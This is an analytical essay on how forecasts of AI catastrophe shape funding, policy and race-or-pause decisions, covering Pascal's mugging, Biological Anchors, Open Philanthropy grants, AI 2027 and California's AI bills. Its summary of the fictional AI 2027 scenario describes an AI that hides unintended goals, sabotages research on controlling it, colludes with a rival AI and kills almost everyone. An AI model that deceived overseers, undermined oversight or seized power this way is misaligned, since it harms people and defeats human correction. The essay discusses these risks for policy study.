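When the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2009 paper on climate change. Scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, so the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the amount of warming increases, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, with no limit as their consumption approaches zero. In his model, the expected benefit of guaranteeing future people one more unit of consumption is infinite, so people today should be willing to give up almost anything to provide it.

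Suppose a loss of 10 units has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 units has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds one unit to the expected loss, which therefore has no limit. If the probabilities for the same losses instead start at 1 in 100 and fall a hundredfold at each step, the expected loss is only about 0.11 units.

William Nordhaus replied that the infinite result requires very special conditions and disappears once the loss has a ceiling. In the example with the slowly falling probabilities, a ceiling of a million units gives an expected loss of 6, and a ceiling of a billion gives 9. People also behave as if there were a ceiling, since they cross roads and would not pay everything they own to escape a one-in-a-million chance of death. Weitzman considered ceilings too, but warned that with a fat enough tail the answer could depend heavily on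 where the analyst set them.

A society that faces several fat-tailed dangers can't spend nearly all it has on each of them. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that it may be right to prevent some catastrophes and not others, even when preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

Philosophers discuss a similar problem called Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. The stranger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 1,000 days, far more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal lowers his probability, the stranger can raise the offer.

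Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep his wallet, but every explanation of why has a drawback. He could cap the value of any outcome, but near the cap he would hardly care whether a billion more people lived or died. He could treat any probability below some threshold as zero, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and he could then ignore a serious danger by dividing it into enough small ones. It also seems reasonable to believe the stranger less as his promises grow, but this works only if Pascal's probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, which the evidence doesn't always justify. Finally, he might think that handing over the wallet is just as likely to cause some vast harm as to earn the reward, so the two possibilities cancel out.

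People insure themselves against chances much smaller than 5%, so someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction is not in Pascal's position. But a single grant or regulation may change the probability by only a tiny amount. If 500 trillion people might live in the future, as Sagan estimated, then lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 500,000 lives on average, and almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices justify less because they count only Americans. They imply that the United States should pay up to $646,000 to lower the risk by one in a billion, or to stop a measure that would raise it by the same amount.

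## How do forecasts decide which AI safety work gets funded?

A private donor can act on a forecast without persuading voters that it is right. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its forecasts about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, listed three probabilities and how much an entrant would have to change each one to win $500,000.

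| Proposition | The fund's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

For the first two propositions, the prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the probability below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead described the figures as fair betting odds and said they were his own, not necessarily his colleagues'. He wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". The fund might learn that its AI work was a "misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more attention, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem.

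Beckstead gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but his description of his views implies about 40%. Multiplying this by 15% gives a 6% chance that AGI arrives by then and causes such a catastrophe. An entry that won the $500,000 on the first proposition would have lowered the 6% to about 3% or raised it to about 14%. Even 3% could justify more spending than any foundation can afford, provided the grants work, so the fund needed the numbers mainly to compare AI with its other causes.

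An entrant who showed that AGI is almost impossible to control might have won the prize for raising the first figure to 35% and also given the fund a reason to stop paying for control research.

Beckstead expected some entrants to doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so he planned for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the large prizes, that entrant would receive at least $200,000. But FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

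### Biological anchors

Beckstead relied heavily on reports from Open Philanthropy, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, so the two funders' timelines were not independent. Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety since 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

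Cotra assumed that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as AGI, will arrive once somebody can afford enough computation to train it. She first estimated how many basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training would have taken with 2020 methods. Nobody knows that number, so she used six comparisons with biology. A reader of Yudkowsky's post attacking the model, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), copied out her median figures.

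| Anchor | What it compares AI training to | FLOP needed in 2020 | Time for the need to halve | FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain learning as it grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network learning from short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
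| Medium horizon | A brain-like network learning from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network learning from very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time because researchers find better algorithms. In image recognition, the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI and a limit to how far each estimate of the required computation could fall.

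She then projected how much computation the leading developers could buy, which is their budget multiplied by the FLOP they get per dollar. She expected billion-dollar training runs by 2025. Under each anchor, transformative AI becomes affordable when

FLOP needed in 2020 ÷ gain from better algorithms ≤ budget × FLOP per dollar.

Each anchor is a range of possible values. Cotra gave the six anchors different weights, combined them, and calculated the probability that developers could afford the training in each year. That probability passed 50% around 2050.

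A simple example shows how much the result depends on the first step. Suppose the computation needed halves every three years and the affordable computation doubles every two. The gap between them then halves every 1.2 years, so two people whose estimates of the computation needed differ a thousandfold will give dates 12 years apart. The highest median in the table is ten trillion times the lowest, a difference of about 52 years at these rates.

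Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, put his own assumptions into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky responded that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo said he remembered his intuitions changing as he tried out the model. Both can happen, and readers can't tell from the spreadsheet which did.

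Open Philanthropy published the model, and Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022. In a guide to its staff's writings, Open Philanthropy says that it has no institutional view on AI and that staff often disagree. But Rohin Shah, who had worked at a research centre it funded, thought it fair to say that, as of 2020, the organisation's median estimate was about 30 years to AGI and that it put the risk of "utter AI ruin" at about 10%.

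### The 2023 worldviews contest

After the Future Fund's collapse, Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reports 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. The judges rewarded new considerations, and entries could win without changing a stated probability. The judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft does not report that any entry changed the funder's estimates or its grants.

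Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

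In 2024 Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official grant area. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) lists the institute and the forecasting site Metaculus among earlier grantees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has also received grants. Much of the evidence about how fast AI is advancing therefore comes from organisations that depend partly on a funder that already considers AI dangerous.

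### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky charged that invalid reasoning had led Open Philanthropy to timelines that were too long and risk estimates that were too low, and that these beliefs controlled its grants. He blamed Cotra's model for the timelines and a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, for the risk estimates. Carlsmith's report arrived at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps towards catastrophe, so small differences in those probabilities can change the result a lot. With six steps, raising each probability from 60% to 80% raises the result from 5% to 26%.

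Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Showing that Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissent, or had conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, would not satisfy him. He compared the concession to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that it has a 10% chance of going down within a week. He has a stake in the matter because his institute, MIRI, had sought money from Open Philanthropy.

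Buck Shlegeris replied that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than the ones Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought grants could do the most good in those cases. Shlegeris also has a stake, since he runs Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. On timelines, he could point to a public document from 2016, in which Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area anyway, but that his belief in at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to giving it such high priority. Shlegeris admitted that he had presented no similar evidence about estimates of risk.

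Karnofsky also replied, saying that he now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50% and that his earlier timelines may count as bad, but that a poor prediction doesn't prove a poor decision. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a good deal of time asking what the organisation should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. People with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted it to spend faster, with more money for technical research and less for policy, and he thinks following their advice would often have led to worse results.

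These answers address the charge about grants and timelines fairly well, because a funder whose median forecast for AI is 2050 can still spend its money on the chance that AI arrives as early as 2030. They do less to answer Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity, because outsiders who heard only the 2050 median had little reason to hurry. Shlegeris said that Open Philanthropy had publicly encouraged people to plan for AI in less than 30 years, but conceded that this did not contradict what Yudkowsky had written.

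### Three years or fifteen

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects. Technical work on current AI models produces 30 units of useful results within a year. A training programme takes two years, after which its graduates produce 10 units a year until AGI arrives. A policy campaign produces nothing for five years and then a law worth 100 units.

| Project | If AGI is 3 years away | If AGI is 15 years away |
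|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 30 | 30 |
| Training researchers | 10 | 130 |
| Policy work | 0 | 100 |

Technical work ranks first on the three-year timeline and last on the fifteen-year one. If the funder gives the shorter timeline a 20% chance and the longer one 80%, training is worth 106 units on average, policy 80 and technical work 30.

Shlegeris and Shah would object that a unit of work is worth more on the short timeline, when few other people have time to help. That could reverse the ranking, but only if the advantage is large. If the short timeline has a 20% chance, a unit of work there has to be worth more than 20 times as much as on the long one before technical work beats training. At 50%, the threshold falls to five times. A funder who puts the advantage at ten times would therefore choose training under the first forecast and technical work under the second.

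In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Someone sure in 2019 that AGI would arrive by 2022 would have had little reason to make that grant.

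### The grants up to 2026

Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety that year and had been spending too slowly. It attributed this to difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants.

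In its letter, Coefficient Giving revises the 2024 figure to $46 million and reports $157 million for 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Both figures cover only technical work, not policy. Across all its causes, the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025.

The letter, dated March 2026, warns that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. In September the funder invited people to found such organisations, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Coefficient Giving's announcement of the scheme, *Project Tailwind*, gives this reason: "The world is not ready for transformative AI." The funder's biosecurity team appealed more directly to urgency, saying in a message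 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that the window for reducing the risk from engineered biological threats "may be short". It said it therefore wanted to expand quickly and expected to direct over $100 million in 2026.

### Did the forecasts move the money?

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety five years before Cotra finished her model, so the model can't be the reason the funding began. Karnofsky's rougher 2016 forecast probably led Open Philanthropy to spend more, if his own account is right.

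The growth in 2025 had other causes as well. Coefficient Giving says that more capable AI had made safety experiments more productive, so that research now lacked money and people more than ideas. A funder could accept that observation about existing models without any view on when AGI will arrive. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had spent most of his time there on global health and was initially sceptical of the AI work. He writes in the letter that people with short timelines have predicted much better than he did. He also cites the 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy had honoured three years earlier for challenging its concern about AI. The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, which helped persuade Berger to take short timelines more seriously.

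Yudkowsky suspects that money also shapes forecasts. He thinks funders select people who share their views, and that researchers know "where their bread is buttered". Shah recalled that someone from Open Philanthropy had refused to tell him what they believed on one question, so that grantees wouldn't adopt the funder's opinions. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that superforecasters had been far less impressed by AI than the funder's staff. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, although Cotra had already predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they would have named a larger figure.

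Yudkowsky replied that the funder might secretly prefer critics who thought it worried too much. He noted that its 2023 contest had given all the prize money to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. At least four of the six winning titles do point in that direction, and none clearly points the other way. To tell whether the judges were biased, one would need to know how many of the 135 entries argued for shorter timelines or higher risk, and how good those entries were.

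A better comparison comes from AI forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, commissioned with its funding. Those forecasters also badly underestimated progress. Since forecasters with and without Open Philanthropy's money made the same mistake, the funder's influence is probably not the main explanation. Both cases concern test scores and costs, though, not extinction.

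Internal records would provide more direct evidence. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers have often recorded predictions about the grants they approve. If they also recorded their timelines, a researcher could check whether grants changed after the timelines did, and whether grantmakers with different timelines chose different projects. Public records are a poor substitute because the grants database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, and published forecasts may not be the ones that people acted on. One participant in the discussion remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared drawing others into AI development.

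Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether shorter forecasts had caused grants to grow, because rapid progress in AI both shortens forecasts and makes AI investors richer. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India valued the couple's stake at about $500 million. They have moved it into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked a possible $40 billion a year in new philanthropy to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since gone public.

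Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported that Anthropic's Claude gave this a 10% chance, and said their own guess would have been higher. A crash would help separate the effect of donors' wealth on funding from the effect of their views on AGI timing if it came from something like higher interest rates, which would make donors poorer without changing anyone's view of when AGI will arrive.

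## How can one AI scenario be read as a reason to race, to slow down or to do nothing?

*AI 2027* introduced short AI timelines to many people who had never heard of Biological Anchors or the funders who debated it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks of its release in April 2025. Some readers concluded that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does, while others concluded that everybody must slow down. When the lead author later moved his predicted dates further into the future, critics said the scenario could be ignored.

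### How the story goes

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to do AI research. Each system speeds up work on the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of research on algorithms |
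|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as top research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with more and faster copies | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 times |

The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains these systems. It mostly rewards them for completing difficult tasks. It also tries to reward honesty but can check it only on narrow questions, so a system that merely appears honest scores just as well. Agent-4 ends up with goals that OpenBrain didn't intend and hides them. Meanwhile, Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2, and China's leading developer is only two months behind. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on how to control it, the company can't stop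 using it without risking its lead.

A committee of executives and officials has to decide. In one ending it votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of the American government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the machines, and in mid-2030, in the AI Futures Project's telling, the resulting AI kills almost everyone. (The AI Futures Project is the non-profit behind the scenario.)

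In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then trains less capable models that reason in plain English, so that people can read what they are planning. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the first ending. The president forces OpenBrain's American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. He at first tries to defeat China outright, but the two countries make a deal in July. Humanity survives, and a small committee controls the superintelligence.

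People who want to slow down can cite the first ending, in which racing kills everyone, while those who want to race can cite the second, in which OpenBrain can be careful because the United States has far more computing power than China. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave neither ending a probability, so readers can't tell from the scenario how much the committee's vote changes the risk.

AI 2027 denied that it was recommending anything and said its goal was accuracy. It invited readers to bet against its predictions and write rival scenarios. It did judge slowing down to be the better choice for the scenario's committee, but it rejected many of the other decisions in both endings. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland added that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true, and that they were "emphatically" not doing so.

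Max Harms, who reviewed the scenario for MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, considers the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. If he is right, a slowdown that starts in October 2027 comes too late. That could be a reason to stop much earlier or to give up.

### Racing against China

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

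Readers of the scenario disagreed about this answer. Some thought it showed that *AI 2027* had failed, because Vance had read about a fatal race and still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were delighted that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable, after officials in Washington had talked for a decade about beating China. Vance's objection was about what China would do, and he did not say that the risk was too small to justify a pause. A reliable way to check on China might therefore answer his objection, but a better forecast of the danger wouldn't.

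Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, had already made a full case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and he expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. These forecasts largely match those in *AI 2027*. But Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to build it first. He wanted much tighter security at the AI companies, and expected the government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028.

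Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and used it as another argument for a lead. A country that is two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety, he argued, while one that is two months ahead can't. This is a good reason to want a lead, but only if the leader does slow down when the time comes. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence about real governments, but it illustrates how that condition could fail. Aschenbrenner's plan could also shorten the American lead if China responds by speeding up.

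### When does it pay to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a country that cares only about itself should pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

In the model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that pauses still develops AI, but slowly and with maximum safety, so one country eventually wins whatever they choose. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0. A catastrophe is a loss of C for each country. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

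Suppose the countries are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% under the settings of the paper's main example. A country that races while its rival pauses can therefore expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

The same method gives the other payoffs. The table shows them for three values of C.

| What the countries do | Our payoff if C = 1 | Our payoff if C = 5 | Our payoff if C = 12 |
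|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race, they pause | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| We pause, they race | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.29 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.38 |

When C is 1, we should race whatever the other country does, because racing gives us 0.57 instead of 0.50 if they pause, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if they race. The other country reasons in the same way, so both race and end up with 0.28, although they could have had 0.50 by pausing together. When C is 5, we should do whatever we expect the other country to do. When C is 12, we should pause even if they race.

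The switches happen when C is about 1.6 and about 8.9. These values can be understood through a choice between losing the race safely and taking a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. Leaders who would accept a 39% chance of catastrophe have a C below 1.6 and will race whatever the other side does. Leaders who would refuse even a 10% chance have a C above 8.9 and will pause whatever the other side does. Leaders in between will do what they expect the other side to do, and Vance's answer to Douthat sounds like it belongs to this middle group.

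The decision to race depends as much on fear of the rival as on fear of the technology. If losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0.3 instead of 0, because the loser shares in the new medicines and isn't conquered, the two values of C at which leaders change course fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Leaders with a C of 1 would then keep to a joint pause they would otherwise break. Aschenbrenner's readers, who expect the loser to lose everything, would have to fear catastrophe much more before they stopped.

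On the assumptions Roussel and colleagues make, someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI has a stronger reason to seek an agreement to pause and a weaker reason to pause without one. If the risk of catastrophe from racing is 30% instead of 15%, the formula implies that a joint pause holds once C passes 0.6, but that pausing alone makes sense only when C is above 21. This is because they assume that a country gains speed by giving up safety, so a more reckless rival is also harder to beat.

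The result changes again if one country has a lead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries made the same choice. If C is 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The country that is behind prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but it would do better still by agreeing to pause and then cheating. So China could sincerely want a treaty, as it does in *AI 2027*, and still be tempted to break it.

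The 15% figure is weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which respondents estimated how likely AI is to have terrible results, but did not compare racing with pausing. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker who chooses once, and it leaves out the problem of checking whether the other side has really paused.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more realistic because people are more worried about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The polls show widespread concern among Americans, but they are weak evidence of the value of C for the few people in Washington and Beijing who would make the decision.

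### A plan for 2040

In July 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* did make a recommendation, proposing in a new essay to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, are among its six authors, who argue that a process now on course to take a year should take about a decade. That would give researchers time to learn how to control AI and governments time to prepare for lost jobs and concentrated power.

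The plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States, China and the other major powers. Several companies in several countries would continue to build more capable AI, but slowly and openly. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, describe a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. They also say the authors want the process to stay reversible and the economy to keep growing fast.

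In the model of Roussel and colleagues, openness would make an agreement to pause easier to keep because it would help laggards catch up, though this might also make the race worse. A joint pause between equals holds once C passes 1.6, but if one country has a 90% chance of winning, C has to pass 3.7 before the other stops wanting to cheat. But they expect a pause to become harder to sustain as more countries join the race, and spreading the technology more widely could bring more countries in.

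Verification is harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland had compared several methods in the second ending of *AI 2027*. The simplest is for both countries to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would be extremely expensive, and each side would assume that the other had hidden some chips. A secret data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at about 5% of the old speed. Over ten years it would make about six months of progress at the old speed, three times the lead OpenBrain is afraid of losing.

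The alternative is to fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. Permitted research could then continue in large monitored data centres, and researchers in small secret ones would find it hard to keep up. The 2040 plan would have the same advantage, because it slows research without stopping it. But both countries would have to help design the devices and watch each other install them. In the scenario, very advanced AI does much of the planning for this. Countries that signed a treaty before such AI existed would have to plan without its help.

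Politics is the most obvious obstacle. Axios listed a deadlocked Congress, an American administration that had only just come round to AI safety, and tensions with China. Kokotajlo answered that it is still worth recommending the right policy to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but an official deciding how much effort to put into it also needs to know how likely an agreement is and what happens if only one side keeps it. Unless its C is very high, the country that pauses alone does worse in the payoff table than it would by racing.

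Even if a delay succeeds, people would die during it of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom calculated that people who care only about their own life expectancy may do better waiting months rather than a decade. Someone can therefore believe every step of *AI 2027* and still think that 2040 is too long to wait for superintelligence.

### The dates move

In July 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland updated their timelines model, which made its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. That November, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that he now tended to say "around 2030". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, treated the change as discrediting the forecast. So did Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who suggested that it needed a new name.

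The forecasters replied that 2027 had not been their median when they published the scenario. They added a note to the website explaining that it had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, had been 2030. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's schedule had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

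The most likely year can come well before the median because many things can delay AI and few can speed it up. Suppose there is a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. Each is unlikely, so none of them belongs in a story about the most likely course of events. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

The reply is accurate, and the first footnote had included the same point from the start. Krishnan's complaint about the presentation is still partly fair. The title gave a single year and the opening called the scenario the authors' "best guess", while readers had to open a footnote to learn that the medians were later. Anyone who planned around 2027 because of the title was using an earlier date than the authors expected.

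In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved their forecasts earlier again in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they thought the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months. A critic who counted the delay in November as evidence against the scenario should count this revision as evidence for it. Both are changes of opinion by the same small group, and their value as evidence depends on whether the measurements behind them are sound.

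Some critics examined the calculations. Peter Johnson, a commenter on the timelines model, objected that it assumed such a steep acceleration that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted they had built that part quickly and roughly, and should have been clearer about how strongly it affected the result. They defended the acceleration as a real possibility, and said they had relied more on a second model that had less of this problem. Johnson's objection gives an official a reason to trust the dates less, whether the next revision makes them earlier or later.

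### Would a missed date refute the story?

It is too early to say that the scenario's main dates were wrong, since its superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027. If 2027 ends without one, how much that counts against the rest of the scenario depends on how confident its believers were about the date.

A reader might give the causal chain a 50% chance of being right, and think a superhuman coder has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the chain is right and no chance if it is wrong. If 2027 ends without one, her confidence in the chain should fall from 50% to 43%. If she had put the chance at 90% instead of 25%, her confidence should fall to 9%. A missed date is therefore much stronger evidence against people who were sure of 2027 than against people who named it as one likely year among several.

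Steve Newman, a software engineer, challenged the scenario's step from automated coding to superintelligence. The authors estimated that this step would take researchers about a hundred years without AI's help and about a year with it. Newman pointed out that this requires nearly every part of the research to speed up enormously. If AI does 95% of the work a thousand times faster and the other 5% takes as long as before, the step still takes about five years.

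Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI better than the best people at every research task would leave no slow tasks for people to do. He agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research, unless AI also became much better at choosing which experiments to run. If superhuman coders arrive on schedule but research hardly speeds up, Newman will have been right about the chain of events.

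Kokotajlo and Lifland named another weak point in their own scenario. Agent-4 can hide its plans partly because it no longer reasons in words that people can read. The two wrote that if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will catch bad intentions much more easily and the story will be considerably more hopeful. That could be the case whether those systems arrive in 2027 or in 2035.

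A later date doesn't justify doing nothing either. If superintelligence comes in 2032 instead of 2027, emergency measures become harder to justify, but a treaty that takes four years to negotiate becomes possible. An official who dismissed such a treaty in 2025 for lack of time should reconsider it if the forecast moves to 2032. To justify inaction, Marcus and Krishnan would have to show that the dangerous steps are very unlikely at any date, or that no available measure would make them less likely.

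## When have governments and AI companies acted on forecasts of AI catastrophe?

American states have passed laws on advanced AI to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. The AI companies that paused work in the summer of 2026 were reacting to what their own models had just done. Neither the states nor the companies had to settle on a probability of extinction before acting.

### California's veto and second attempt

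In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. In the bill's findings, the legislature warned that future AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction, but gave no probability or date. Hinton supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it.

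Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to the bill's design. It covered models according to their size and cost, and he thought this might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also took no account of whether people used a model in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do. Like Baker in the example of the three officials, Newsom accepted the danger but doubted the measure. But a rule that misses small models can still lower the risk from large ones. A false sense of security would outweigh that benefit only if it led people to drop other precautions.

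Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In their June 2025 report, they argued that governments don't always have to wait for a harm to occur before acting, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Wiener drew on the report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is almost impossible could easily support the law, since it costs little and covers much smaller disasters.

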